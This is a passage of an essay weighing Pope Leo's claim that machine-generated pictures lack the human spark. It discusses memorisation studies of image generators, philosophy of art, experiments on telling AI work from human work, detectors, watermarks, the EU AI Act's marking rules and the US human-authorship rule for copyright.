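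An automatic test confirmed 94 copies, and the researchers put the total at 109 after checking by eye. That is about one for every 3,200 captions, and they had chosen the captions most likely to produce copies. Most of the copies (58%) were photographs of a recognisable person, and many others showed products or logos. Google's generator Imagen memorised 23 of the 1,000 pictures they tested, a much higher rate, though some of the difference may come from testing only the most duplicated pictures.

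Removing duplicates before training doesn't prevent every kind of copy. In *A Reproducible Extraction of Training Images from Diffusion Models*, Webster (2023) extracted pictures from newer systems, including Stable Diffusion 2.0 and Midjourney v4. He found that even generators without duplicates in their training data could produce "template" copies, which keep most of a picture and vary the rest.

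Exact copies have become much rarer in newer models trained without duplicates, according to *You Don't Need All That Attention* (2026). Part of the improvement was accidental. Kim and No found in *Memorization In Stable Diffusion Is Unexpectedly Driven by CLIP Embeddings* (2026) that early versions of Stable Diffusion padded short requests by repeating the marker for the end of the text. Requests known to trigger copies contained more than 30 of these repeats, and the generator relied on them far too heavily. Version 2.1 switched to different software to process the text, mainly for better performance, and copied much less.

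The size of the training set makes an even clearer difference. Majhi and Bagchi (2026), in *The Null Is the Hard Part*, trained small generators on sets of tiny photographs and drew 500 pictures from each generator:

| Training pictures | Copies among 500 outputs |
| --- | --- |
| 100 | 483 |
| 200 | 401 |
| 500 | 103 |
| 1,000 | 2 |
| 2,000 | 0 |
| 50,000 | 0 |

When researchers trained a generator on 1,000 pictures for three times as long, it made 24 copies. *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize* (2025) offers the explanation that networks tend to learn general patterns first and memorise later, so developers can avoid much of the copying by stopping training early enough.

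It is unclear how often the most popular generators copy in ordinary use. Kim and No write that researchers had not yet systematically examined newer models such as Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX. *GenAI Confessions* (2025) lists ten pictures that Midjourney v6 appears to have memorised, enough to show that the problem persisted but not how common it is. Generators that build a picture piece by piece, as a language model builds a sentence, may be more prone to copying. In *Privacy Attacks on Image AutoRegressive Models* (2025), researchers recovered up to 698 training pictures from such systems in only 5,000 attempts, but they supplied part of each picture themselves.

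Illustrators have good reason to care about copying, and these studies may understate the problem because they measure only near-identical copies, not imitation of an artist's style. Copying matters less for Leo's argument. If generators only reproduced old pictures, it would be easy to say why their output isn't new art. But most of their output isn't a copy, so any difference in kind has to come from the maker.

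### Why origin might matter

Two things can look identical but differ in kind. A perfect forgery of a banknote isn't money, because the central bank didn't issue it. A broken ticket machine that displays the word "sorry" isn't apologising, because apologising means taking responsibility for something, which only a person can do.

The American philosopher Arthur Danto made the same point about art. In *The Transfiguration of the Commonplace* (1981), he imagined a row of identical red canvases. One shows the Red Sea after the Israelites have crossed and the Egyptians have drowned. Another is a Moscow landscape called "Red Square", and another is just a surface with red paint on it. Nobody could tell them apart by looking. Danto's example doesn't depend on God, and it supports Leo's idea that things can differ in what they are before they differ in how they look.

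Leo's argument is strongest if making art is like apologizing, something only a person can do. On this view, an artist shows, tells or works something out, and only someone who lives, intends things and can suffer can do that. An image generator doesn't meet those conditions, so its output is a different kind of thing from art, however beautiful it is.

Antonio Spadaro, a Jesuit and the undersecretary of the department that organised the October meeting, had already argued this in his essay on the encyclical for Commonweal. He starts from a question Henry Kissinger and two co-authors asked in 2021, whether AI should win the Oscar if it wrote the year's best screenplay. Spadaro thinks Leo asks the more basic question of what art contains that a machine can never possess. He answers that a work of art carries "a biography, a desire, a wound", whereas "a machine has no wounds". He argues that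 software can write a flawless sonnet without knowing what it is to be in love, and that what it makes "answers to no one, risks nothing, loses nothing".

The argument is better if the wound stands for vulnerability in general than if it is taken literally, because plenty of good art, from carpets to dance tunes, has no visible connection with anyone's injuries. A cheerful painter can still fail, waste a year or embarrass herself. She also has only so many years to paint, so choosing to make one picture means giving up others.

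Several philosophers have described more exactly how art depends on its maker. Leo Tolstoy, in *What Is Art?* (1898), wrote that an artist consciously passes on feelings he has lived through so that other people feel them too. R. G. Collingwood, in *The Principles of Art* (1938), thought that artists begin with an emotion they don't yet understand and find out what it is by expressing it. He considered someone who knows the desired result beforehand and only chooses the means to be practising a craft. Jerrold Levinson argued in 1979 that something is art if a person seriously intends others to regard it in the ways people have properly regarded earlier art.

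All three theories exclude pictures that a generator produces without human involvement, but each also excludes different human works. Tolstoy's standards led him to reject Beethoven's Ninth Symphony as bad art, although Leo named it in his encyclical as a work that preserves the spark. By Collingwood's standard, an illustrator who exactly fulfils a client's brief is a craftsman rather than an artist, and the same may be true of many of the people Leo wants to defend. Levinson's theory is the broadest because it requires only an intention, not suffering or deep feeling.

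Leo has to choose what a maker needs for its work to count as art. If intentions are enough, a future machine might qualify. The ability to suffer is harder for a machine to acquire, but it is less obvious why art should require it.

### Learning from other people's work

Human artists also learn from other people's pictures. As John Paul II's letter already implied, borrowing alone can't separate them from software.

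Lens learned from 800 million pictures. Someone who looked at a new picture every second for 16 hours a day would need about 38 years to see that many. People and machines certainly learn from different quantities of pictures, but Leo's argument depends on a difference in kind.

His defenders could reply that a painter learns from more than pictures. She has peeled lemons as well as seen paintings of them, so she can compare a painting with a lemon and notice that the colour is wrong. A generator learns only from pictures, words and scores. This is a real difference, although photographs also record real lemons.

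On balance, the objection succeeds against the phrase "based on millions of images created by others". Everyone who makes pictures depends on others, so the phrase adds little to the case for a difference in kind. It is more relevant to whether the companies should have asked the images' creators for permission.

### People who prompt, select and edit

A person who prompts an image generator, rejects ninety pictures, keeps one and repaints its sky clearly has intentions. Photographers also let a device form the image, and few people now deny that photography can be art.

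How much this helps depends on how much of the picture comes from the person's choices. The prompt "a harbour at dawn" leaves almost everything open, including the boats, the weather and the point of view. With Lens, GPT-5.5 fills in many of those details before the generator starts, so the user may not have written the words that guide the picture. Someone who accepts the first result is more like a patron who wanted a painting and ordered it, perhaps with excellent taste, than like the painter.

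Selecting and editing bring the user closer to being the artist. She may reject one image of a harbour because it looks like a postcard and darken another because the dawn is too cheerful. After enough such decisions, the picture can depend on her judgment as much as a photograph depends on the photographer's. There is no exact point at which this happens, just as there is no exact share of a workshop picture that Rubens had to paint himself for it to count as his.

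Some artists who work for the Church accept AI as an aid. The Vatican stamp artist Raúl Berzosa told Catholic Connect, in *Vatican stamp artist of Pope Leo XIV reflects on sacred art*, that artists may use it for inspiration, composition studies or experiments with light. He insisted that human discernment remains essential, especially in sacred art, and he found it "bittersweet" to see software animate his paintings.

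So the argument from origin doesn't prove that nothing made with a generator is art. It does succeed for a picture that somebody requested in a few words and accepted unchanged. Leo's phrase to the artists, "what a machine can generate", fits this narrower claim. But he also wanted to separate human art from what machines produce, and the work of an artist who uses a generator carefully is both.

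### Found objects and chance

In 1917 Marcel Duchamp submitted a factory-made urinal to an exhibition in New York under the title *Fountain*. In 1951 John Cage composed *Music of Changes* by tossing coins to decide much of what the pianist plays. Museums and concert halls have long accepted such works. If art doesn't require an artist to shape the object or choose the notes, it may be unfair to require this of people who use image generators.

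Spadaro anticipates the objection. He writes that artists have "put the artist to death more than once", but always through a deliberate and risky human act, so that even the author's disappearance was a kind of signature. This is a good reply. Duchamp chose the urinal, titled it and risked ridicule, and the organisers refused to show it. Cage tossed coins to compose, but he decided which questions to settle that way.

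But the reply is awkward for Leo. If Duchamp's act turned a urinal into art, then the urinal's origin in a factory didn't matter. An artist could likewise title a generated picture and exhibit it to make a point about harbours or machines. Her exhibit could be art for the same reason as *Fountain*, even if she didn't change a pixel. The picture would not be art before she did this, just as a urinal in a plumber's shop isn't. Spadaro's reply preserves a difference between things that someone has used to mean something and things that nobody has, but that difference is much older than AI and doesn't always separate human art from machine output.

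### Audiences and the mirror

Perhaps the maker matters less than Leo thinks because audiences give a work its meaning. Two American critics, W. K. Wimsatt and Monroe Beardsley, argued in 1946 that an author's intention is not a standard for judging a poem. Roland Barthes, a French critic, went further in 1967 when he announced the death of the author and said a text's unity lies in its readers. If they are right, it seems a generated picture can mean as much as a painted one, provided people respond to it.

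Wimsatt and Beardsley would not have had to agree, because they accepted that the words of a poem come "out of a head, not out of a hat" and denied only that the poet's private intentions determine how good it is. People also often see faces in clouds without thinking that the clouds are portraits. Someone who treasures a letter of condolence and then learns that software wrote and sent it was wrong about what she had received, even if she understood every sentence.

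A determined follower of Barthes can reply that this is a fact about letters, and that a picture is there to be looked at. Leo has no argument that would change such a person's mind. People have a very good reason to care where a picture came from if they want contact with another person, but no reason if they care only about its effect on them.

The Italian artist Michelangelo Pistoletto has suggested a middle position. He is famous for his Mirror Paintings, whose reflective surfaces show visitors themselves and the room. CIRCA's *Michelangelo Pistoletto, Three Mirrors* (2026) cites his description of them as openings that let the world enter. He and Spadaro discussed art, religion and AI in the book of dialogues *Spiritualità*, which Pistoletto talks about in Marsilio Arte's *Religion, art, spirituality and emptiness*.

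According to Spadaro, Pistoletto sees AI as a mirror too, one that has no image of its own and gives people back their own capacity to create worlds. He does not see it as an alien force. Pistoletto also speaks of an "algorithmic spirituality", in which the zeros and ones of computer code correspond to the empty and the full in the great religious traditions. He hopes for what he calls the Third Paradise, a responsible union of nature and technology in which art connects the two.

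The mirror comparison supports Leo in one respect, since a mirror has nothing of its own to express. But it also suggests that people's spark could reach a generated picture by reflection, and Leo would have to explain why that isn't enough. Spadaro reports the idea sympathetically, then returns to human mortality, arguing that a machine can't know what it means to receive time as a gift because it doesn't die.

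The mirror is only partly accurate as a description of the technology. A mirror shows whatever is in front of it, while an image generator relies mostly on pictures made by people elsewhere. In *Michelangelo Pistoletto at 93*, an interview with La Vela (2026), Pistoletto said that the mirror doesn't lie and that people distort the truth. But an image generator can distort the truth before anyone uses it. The Lens team, for example, discarded pictures with low beauty scores before training, so their generator tends to make things look more beautiful than they are.

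Pistoletto's own mirrors illustrate the audience's role better. Visitors supply most of what anyone sees in them, but the works are still his because he decided to put a mirror where people expected a painting.

### Is the spark more than a name?

Leo told the artists that algorithms lack the spark of the human, but he didn't say how he knew. His defenders would do better to replace "the spark" with things there can be evidence for or against, such as having a body, remembering one's life, having intentions and being able to suffer.

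The evidence for a difference in kind is fairly strong for image generators like Lens. The network runs for 20 steps to produce a picture, and because its parameters stay fixed after training, it retains nothing of that picture when the next request arrives. It has no plans for its work and no stake in whether anyone likes it. We can explain everything it does without supposing that it is conscious.

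This argument falls short of proof, because scientists and philosophers have no agreed test for experience, and Leo himself wrote in May that the internal workings of AI systems remain unknown. An AI agent that remembered its earlier pictures, criticised its drafts and worked on a series for months would be a harder case. It might have intentions in some ordinary sense, even if nobody had reason to think it could suffer. But for the generators that worry illustrators, doubts about the spark are a reason to stop using the word, and they give no grounds for thinking that the software has a life to express.

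### Which conclusions need religion

The Immanent Frame's *The Pope's love letter to humanity at the dawn of AI* summarises the religious premise behind the encyclical: God created people in his image, as embodied beings with relationships, feelings and a conscience. An atheist can accept everything after the first part. The Vatican similarly described its account of human intelligence in *Antiqua et Nova* as rooted in both the philosophical and the theological tradition of the Church. The conclusions people draw about art differ in how much of this they need:

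| Conclusion | Does it need a religious premise? | Could better pictures refute it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Things that look alike can differ in kind | No | No |
| Today's image generators don't live or suffer | No | No, but new evidence about the systems could |
| A picture taken unchanged from a generator isn't art | No, but it needs the view that art is someone's act | No |
| Algorithms tend to repeat what has worked before | No | Yes, if the pictures were surprising enough |
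| No machine could ever make art | Yes, or an equally strong claim about what machines can be | No |
| Human creativity shares in God's creation | Yes | No |

The poet Andrew Calis, who edits a Catholic literary magazine, explains why a believer may want the stronger claims. In Dappled Things' *Making All Things New*, he writes that an artist's work echoes God's act of creation and that no machine can replicate it. He then imagines machines that imitate human thought so well that nobody can tell the difference. Without teachings about the soul, he asks, "what criteria will we use to understand ourselves as distinctly human?"

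The secular argument does have criteria, but whether they exclude machines depends on what machines are like. If engineers build something that can suffer and has a life of its own, a secular defender of human art will have to reconsider. Someone who relies on the soul won't have to, provided that God gives souls only to human beings, but that argument persuades only people who already believe in souls. Leo was speaking for a Church that wants cultural institutions of every kind as allies, so the secular version is probably more useful to him, even though he surely believes the religious one.

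### Why better pictures wouldn't settle it

Image generators will probably keep improving, but better pictures can't refute the claim that origin matters. A forged Vermeer is still not a Vermeer, even if no expert can detect the forgery. Spadaro can therefore grant, without weakening his argument, that a machine's screenplay might be faultless, moving and worthy of an Oscar.

Bad pictures don't support the claim either. A generated saint with six fingers shows that the software made a mistake, but human painters make mistakes too. Catholics who cite ugly pictures as evidence that machines lack the spark may lose that evidence with the next version of the software.

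However, the claim could matter more as generated pictures improve. When they were obviously strange, almost anyone could tell them apart from paintings. Pearls and Irritations' *Artificial intelligence as seen by two popes* includes the warning that the more convincingly a machine imitates a human being, the more the human risks losing himself.

A critic who wants to refute the claim has two better options. One is to show that an AI system has experiences and intentions of its own, which would take evidence about the system rather than its pictures. The other is to show that art never needed a maker who meant something by it. Philosophers were arguing about that long before image generators existed, and the beauty of a generated picture isn't evidence for either side.

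## Can people tell human art from machine output?

If a picture's origin matters regardless of its quality, people who care need a way to find out where it came from, and Leo didn't tell the artists how to do that.

People already had trouble telling human art from machine output before Leo's appeal. In 2024 Porter and Machery asked non-experts to sort poems by human poets from poems by GPT-3.5, an older language model. The participants were right 46.6% of the time, slightly worse than chance, according to *The author is dead, but what if they never lived?* (2025). Later in 2024 the blog Astral Codex Ten posted 50 pictures, 26 of them AI-generated, and more than eleven thousand people guessed which were which. Their average score was 60.6%, which Chen, Zhu and Zheng calculated from the full results in *Beauty Is Human* (2026). The blogger had removed AI pictures with garbled text or malformed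 hands, so his test was probably harder than spotting AI pictures in everyday life.

### Paintings and portraits

*Judging AI-generated paintings* (Huang, Shen and Gan, 2026) tested 356 people in China in March 2025. Each person saw six pairs of pictures, each made up of a museum painting and a version by the image generator Stable Diffusion 3.5 with the same subject, composition and style. Asked to pick the AI version, people were right 54.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

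Accuracy varied widely between the pairs. For Frans Hals's *The Merry Drinker*, 86% of participants were right, perhaps because the generator had smoothed out Hals's loose brushwork. For Grant Wood's *American Gothic*, only 33% were right, even though it is one of America's most famous paintings. Wood painted smooth surfaces and stiff figures, which the researchers suspect people now expect from AI pictures.

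Professional training didn't help much. The 57 participants who had it scored 52.6%, statistically no better than guessing. People with some art education scored 58.4%, and people with none scored 46.6%. The test used only six pairs and included few professionals, so I wouldn't read much into the order of the groups. But the results give no sign that trained painters can reliably do what Leo asked.

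People do much better with some kinds of picture. *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits* (2026) describes an online test in which 1,664 people each judged 20 portraits. Some were real photographs and the rest came from ChatGPT-4o or Google's Imagen 3. The average score was 85%. The mix may explain part of this, because two-thirds of the portraits in the pool were AI-generated. But if the website drew on the pool evenly, someone who called every face fake would have scored only about 67%. Everyone also has practice with faces, and a photograph has to match the world in ways that a painting doesn't.

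Liking a picture is a poor guide to who made it. In the Astral Codex Ten test, people judged their own favourite to be human-made 77% of the time, while others said so of the same pictures only 55% of the time. This happened about equally with AI-generated and human favourites. Of the 1,106 people who most disliked AI art, 47% chose an AI-generated favourite, and four-fifths of those believed a human had made it. People seem to assume that a picture that moves them was made by a person. That assumption was often wrong in this test, which is a problem for anyone who hopes to recognise the spark by being moved.

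### Songs and poems

*Echoes of Humanity* (Figueiredo, Martinelli and colleagues, 2025) reports the best music experiment. The researchers used songs that ordinary users had made with the commercial service Suno and shared on Reddit. The human songs came from independent artists and a collection assembled in 2019, before such services existed. In the summer of 2025, 308 listeners each heard four pairs of songs, with one human song and one Suno song in each pair.

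When the two songs were paired at random, listeners who picked one as the AI song were right 53% of the time, no better than chance. When the songs closely resembled each other, they were right 66% of the time, and 75% if the songs had lyrics. Listeners who aren't distracted by a change of style can concentrate on the voice, which may be why similar songs were easier to tell apart. These figures overstate how well listeners did, because they exclude the 43% of cases in which listeners answered that both songs were AI-generated, that neither was, or that they couldn't tell.

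Experience did help with music. People who had played an instrument for more than ten years did better, as did people who already knew about AI music services, but formal musical education didn't help. But the songs dated from 2023 to early 2025, so musicians may find newer ones harder to judge.

For poetry, *Creating a digital poet* (2026) reports a small test with 50 readers, 32 of them humanities students and the rest graduates. Each read three poems by established poets and three by a language model that the researchers had developed into a fictional poet called Naomi Efron. The readers judged 54% of the human poems and 52% of the machine's poems to be human. They were right in 153 of 300 answers, or 51%. The test was small enough to have missed a slight ability to tell the poems apart, but not a useful one.

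The participants did not have to be poets, so the test provides little evidence about experts. *Who Wrote This Line?* (2026), a study of classical Chinese verse, comes closest to testing them. Four readers with more than ten years of literary education each judged 600 poems, and the researchers concluded that human judgment was unreliable for the task.

Together, these experiments suggest that most people can't reliably tell good AI paintings, songs and poems from human ones, and that expertise helps more clearly in music than in painting. The experiments mostly used models from 2025 or earlier, and image generators have improved since.

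### What happens when people are told

Researchers can also test whether people care about origin by showing everyone the same work and changing only the label. Wang, Cao and colleagues (2026) did this in *Where does the bias begin?* with paintings that all came from Google's Gemini 3 Pro Image. They first discarded those that people could recognise as AI-generated. Then 65 people rated 40 paintings in pairs, with one painting in each pair labelled human and the other AI. They gave the "human" paintings an average of 5.29 out of 7 and the "AI" paintings 4.87.

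The gap depended on how people looked at the paintings. In a second experiment, some students saw each painting for half a second while keeping a four-digit number in mind, and others looked for at least five seconds and thought about its meaning. The AI label lowered a painting's rating by 0.11 points in the hurried group and 0.45 in the reflective one. This fits Leo's idea that art rewards a slow gaze, since people who look for someone's meaning are disappointed to learn that no one meant anything by the work. But the researchers had told the reflective group to consider the "intended creative meaning", and that instruction could itself have lowered their ratings of paintings labeled as AI-made.

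AI labels have a similar effect on ratings of writing. Michigan Ross' *Readers Less Favorable Toward AI-Generated Creative Writing, Berg Research Finds* summarises 16 experiments with about 27,000 people, in which an AI label lowered ratings by 6.2% on average. Giving the software a name and a gender didn't reliably reduce the effect, according to Dolan's *People consistently devalue creative writing generated by artificial intelligence* (2026). Readers marked down stories supposedly written by a person using AI as a tool as much as stories supposedly written by AI alone.

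*Bias Against Artificial Intelligence in Visual Art* (De Rooij, 2025) pooled the earlier studies. Labelling a work as AI-made slightly lowered how much people liked it and how beautiful they found it, and moderately lowered how much meaning and skill they saw in it. Older people penalised AI more than younger people did, so the effect may fade. De Rooij also warned that many of the studies described AI as an independent artist, which isn't how artists normally use it (reported in Dolan, 2026, *Bias against AI art is so deep it changes how viewers perceive*).

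An artist called SHL0MS gave a less scientific demonstration in May 2026. He posted part of a real Monet on X, labelled it as AI-generated and asked people what made it inferior to a real Monet. Fortune (2026) reports that respondents found plenty wrong with its depth and colour, and that one wrote more than 700 words on its faults. The question was leading, and people who recognised the painting had less reason to answer it. Even so, the replies show how easily a label can lead people to see faults.

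### Whether people pay for a human maker

Ratings are cheap, so money is a better test of how much people care. The results are much less encouraging for artists.

Columbia Business School describes an exercise in which people valued AI-labelled art 62% less than art labelled human-made. But the human label made a difference only when people saw it beside an AI label. When they saw human-labelled work on its own, they valued it no more than the same work with no label.

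*AI Bias for Creative Writing* (Abel and Johnson, 2025) tested with real payments whether people value a story less when they know AI wrote it. The researchers gave 654 Americans the first half of a story by GPT-4. Half of the readers believed that the novelist Jason Brown had written it, and the rest knew that ChatGPT had. The researchers then asked how much of a 50-cent bonus they would give up to read the end. Readers who knew about the AI rated the story noticeably lower, by 0.28 standard deviations, but the average offers differed by only 0.2 cents. More than a third of readers said they would pay more for human writing, but even their offers showed no such preference. Because they were already halfway through the story, readers may simply have wanted to know what happened.

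The largest market experiment used computer games. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *Creative destruction*, had people design small games with an AI coding agent, while another AI designed games on its own. Buyers then bid real money to play. In the first study, they offered an average of 47 cents for the AI's games and 37 cents for those people designed. Games by 180 professionals from creative industries also lost to the AI's.

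Telling buyers who had designed each game barely changed what they paid. Across the studies, the AI's games earned 6.8 cents more than people's games when buyers didn't know the designer and 6.0 cents more when they did. Buyers who had to guess couldn't tell the difference. They thought it about 59% likely that a person had designed an AI's game and 58% likely for a person's game.

Playing a simple game for a minute is unlike looking at an altarpiece, and the human designers had also used AI, so nobody was choosing between handmade and machine-made work. People who buy a painting from an artist they know may behave very differently. Heinrich et al. (*Valuing AI Art*, 2026) planned a closer test for the summer of 2026, with auctions of artworks and of mugs with poems on them, but it is unclear what they found. For now, I doubt that labels alone would raise illustrators' incomes much, because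 clients usually already know whether they are paying a person, and many have chosen AI anyway.

These experiments measure what people value and can't show what art is. In Wang and colleagues' study, every painting came from the same generator. People who preferred the "human" ones were mistaken about their origin, and their preference didn't make the pictures human art. Likewise, if everybody stopped caring who made a picture, Leo could still say that the difference was real. The experiments do matter for his appeal to the public, because a distinction will be hard to maintain if people consider it important only when a researcher asks about it.

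### Detection software

Since people can't rely on their eyes and ears, they may turn to software. A detector is usually a neural network trained on many examples of human and AI work. It scores a work based on statistical traces that people overlook, such as unusual regularities in the fine texture of a picture. The user, or the company that sells the detector, decides how high the score must be before the work counts as AI-generated.

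*Interpretation of AI-Generated vs. Human-Made Images* reports that good commercial picture detectors are more than 98% accurate. That is far better than people manage, but the errors can still cause a lot of harm. If a diocese receives 1,000 entries for an art competition, 50 of them AI-generated, a detector that correctly classifies 98% of each kind will catch 49 of the 50. It will also flag 19 of the 950 human entries, so more than a quarter of the 68 flagged entries will come from artists wrongly suspected of using AI.

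Accuracy also tends to fall when a detector checks work from a generator it wasn't trained on, or a picture that someone has shrunk, compressed or edited. If all the AI songs in a detector's training set are pop and all the human ones are jazz, it may learn to recognise jazz rather than human music. *MUSEBENCH* (2026), a test set for detectors of AI music, therefore includes songs from ten generators and matches them in style to human music. For Chinese poems, the four readers in *Who Wrote This Line?* did slightly better than one type of detector and worse than another.

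Mixed work is even harder to classify. If an artist repaints half of a generated picture, neither "human" nor "AI" is correct. A detector's score measures its confidence, so a score of 50% wouldn't mean that a machine did half the work.

### Watermarks, signed records and human-made labels

Detection is easier when the generator adds a watermark as it makes a picture. The watermark is a faint pattern that people can't see but software with the right key can find. In a simplified version, the key marks 10,000 spots as "lighter" or "darker", and the generator nudges each spot in that direction. An ordinary picture will match the key at about 5,000 spots, give or take 50 or so. A picture that matches at 5,300 almost certainly carries the watermark.

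Only some AI-generated pictures have a watermark. People who run a downloaded generator on their own computer can often switch the watermark off, and running a picture through a second generator may destroy it. A missing watermark is therefore no evidence that a person made the picture. A watermark can also make human work look machine-made, for example if a painter uses an AI tool to remove dust from a photograph of her canvas and the tool marks the whole file.

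C2PA, the leading standard for signed records, lets a camera or editing program attach a statement of where a file came from and what has happened to it since. The camera or program computes a short code from the file and signs it with a secret key. Anyone can check whether the picture was changed afterwards, because a changed picture no longer matches the code. Unlike a watermark, a signed record can support an honest artist's claim to have made a drawing, since it can show the stages of the work.

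But the record is easy to lose. Screenshots don't carry it, and many websites strip it from uploaded pictures. The signature also guarantees only which device or company made the statement. Someone can point a signing camera at a generated picture on a screen and get a valid record of a photograph.

Human-made labels are the simplest option. In 2025 the Authors Guild, an American writers' organisation, introduced a "Human Authored" mark for books whose text a person wrote. The mark allows minor uses of AI, such as spelling checks, and depends mainly on the author's word. *Human-made vs. AI-generated* explains that such labels are attractive because they suggest to viewers that somebody invested time, skill and care. Dishonest sellers therefore have a reason to use them too.

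For Leo's purposes, I think labeling work as human-made is more promising than labeling work as AI-generated. People who most want to hide their use of AI have little reason to label what they generate, and if some AI pictures carry labels, viewers may assume that all the others are human. Artists who want recognition for their own work have good reason to save sketches and let people into the studio. A museum or parish that commissions a painting can visit the painter. Such visits don't help people scrolling through pictures on a phone, who probably need help most.

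### The marking rules in Europe

The European Union has made some of this compulsory. The transparency duties in its AI Act have applied since 2 August 2026. Generators already on the market before then had until 2 December to comply, according to Addleshaw Goddard (2026).

The Act requires companies that provide generators to mark the output so that software can detect it. People and organisations that use generators professionally must disclose deepfakes, which are realistic fakes of people, places or events, and AI-generated text on matters of public interest. A voluntary code, introduced on the European Commission's page *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, explains how to comply. Reed Smith reports that the code appeared on 10 June 2026 and has since been formally judged adequate.

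These rules address less of Leo's concern than they seem to. A generated painting of an imaginary harbour needs a machine-readable mark, but it usually isn't a deepfake, so whoever hangs it in a gallery doesn't have to tell visitors that AI made it. The lawmakers wanted to prevent deception about the real world, which a picture of an imaginary harbour doesn't cause. Even for deepfakes, the Act lets artists disclose the use of AI in a way that doesn't spoil the work.

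The Act has no separate category for mixed work. Providers don't have to mark the output of tools that only help with standard editing or don't substantially change the user's input. If an artist generates a picture and then paints over most of it, the generated file should have carried a mark, but she has no general duty to say how much of the final picture is hers.

### The human authorship rule in the United States

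American copyright law depends on who made a work. The computer scientist Stephen Thaler tried to register a picture called *A Recent Entrance to Paradise* and named his AI system as its author. The Copyright Office refused, and a federal appeals court upheld the refusal in 2025. On 2 March 2026 the Supreme Court declined without comment to hear his appeal (Bomboy, 2026, *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright*).

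The Supreme Court doesn't endorse a ruling by refusing to review it, so the law firm Knobbe Martens slightly overstates the effect when it writes that the refusal essentially applies the rule nationwide. But the Copyright Office follows the rule everywhere, so the practical effect is much the same.

Thaler's case was unusually simple. In comments for a Mondaq article, he said he had neither prompted the system nor edited the picture. Most people who use image generators do at least one of these, and the courts haven't settled how much human involvement is enough for copyright. The Copyright Office decides case by case. It said in 2025 that prompts alone generally don't give people enough control to make them authors, but that people can copyright what they add or change and how they select and arrange generated material. In 2023 it had protected a comic book's text and arrangement but not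 the individual pictures from Midjourney.

An artist who repaints the sky in an AI-generated picture of a harbour can hold copyright in the sky but not the boats. Copyright law handles mixed work more precisely than Leo's contrast between human art and machine output does, though it settles only who may stop others from copying the picture.

The rule can't be used to identify AI pictures either, because the Copyright Office mostly relies on applicants to disclose what a machine generated. The rule gives artists who use AI a financial reason to understate how much they used it, but also a reason to keep their drafts. Knobbe Martens advises people who want copyright in such work to document their own creative contribution thoroughly.
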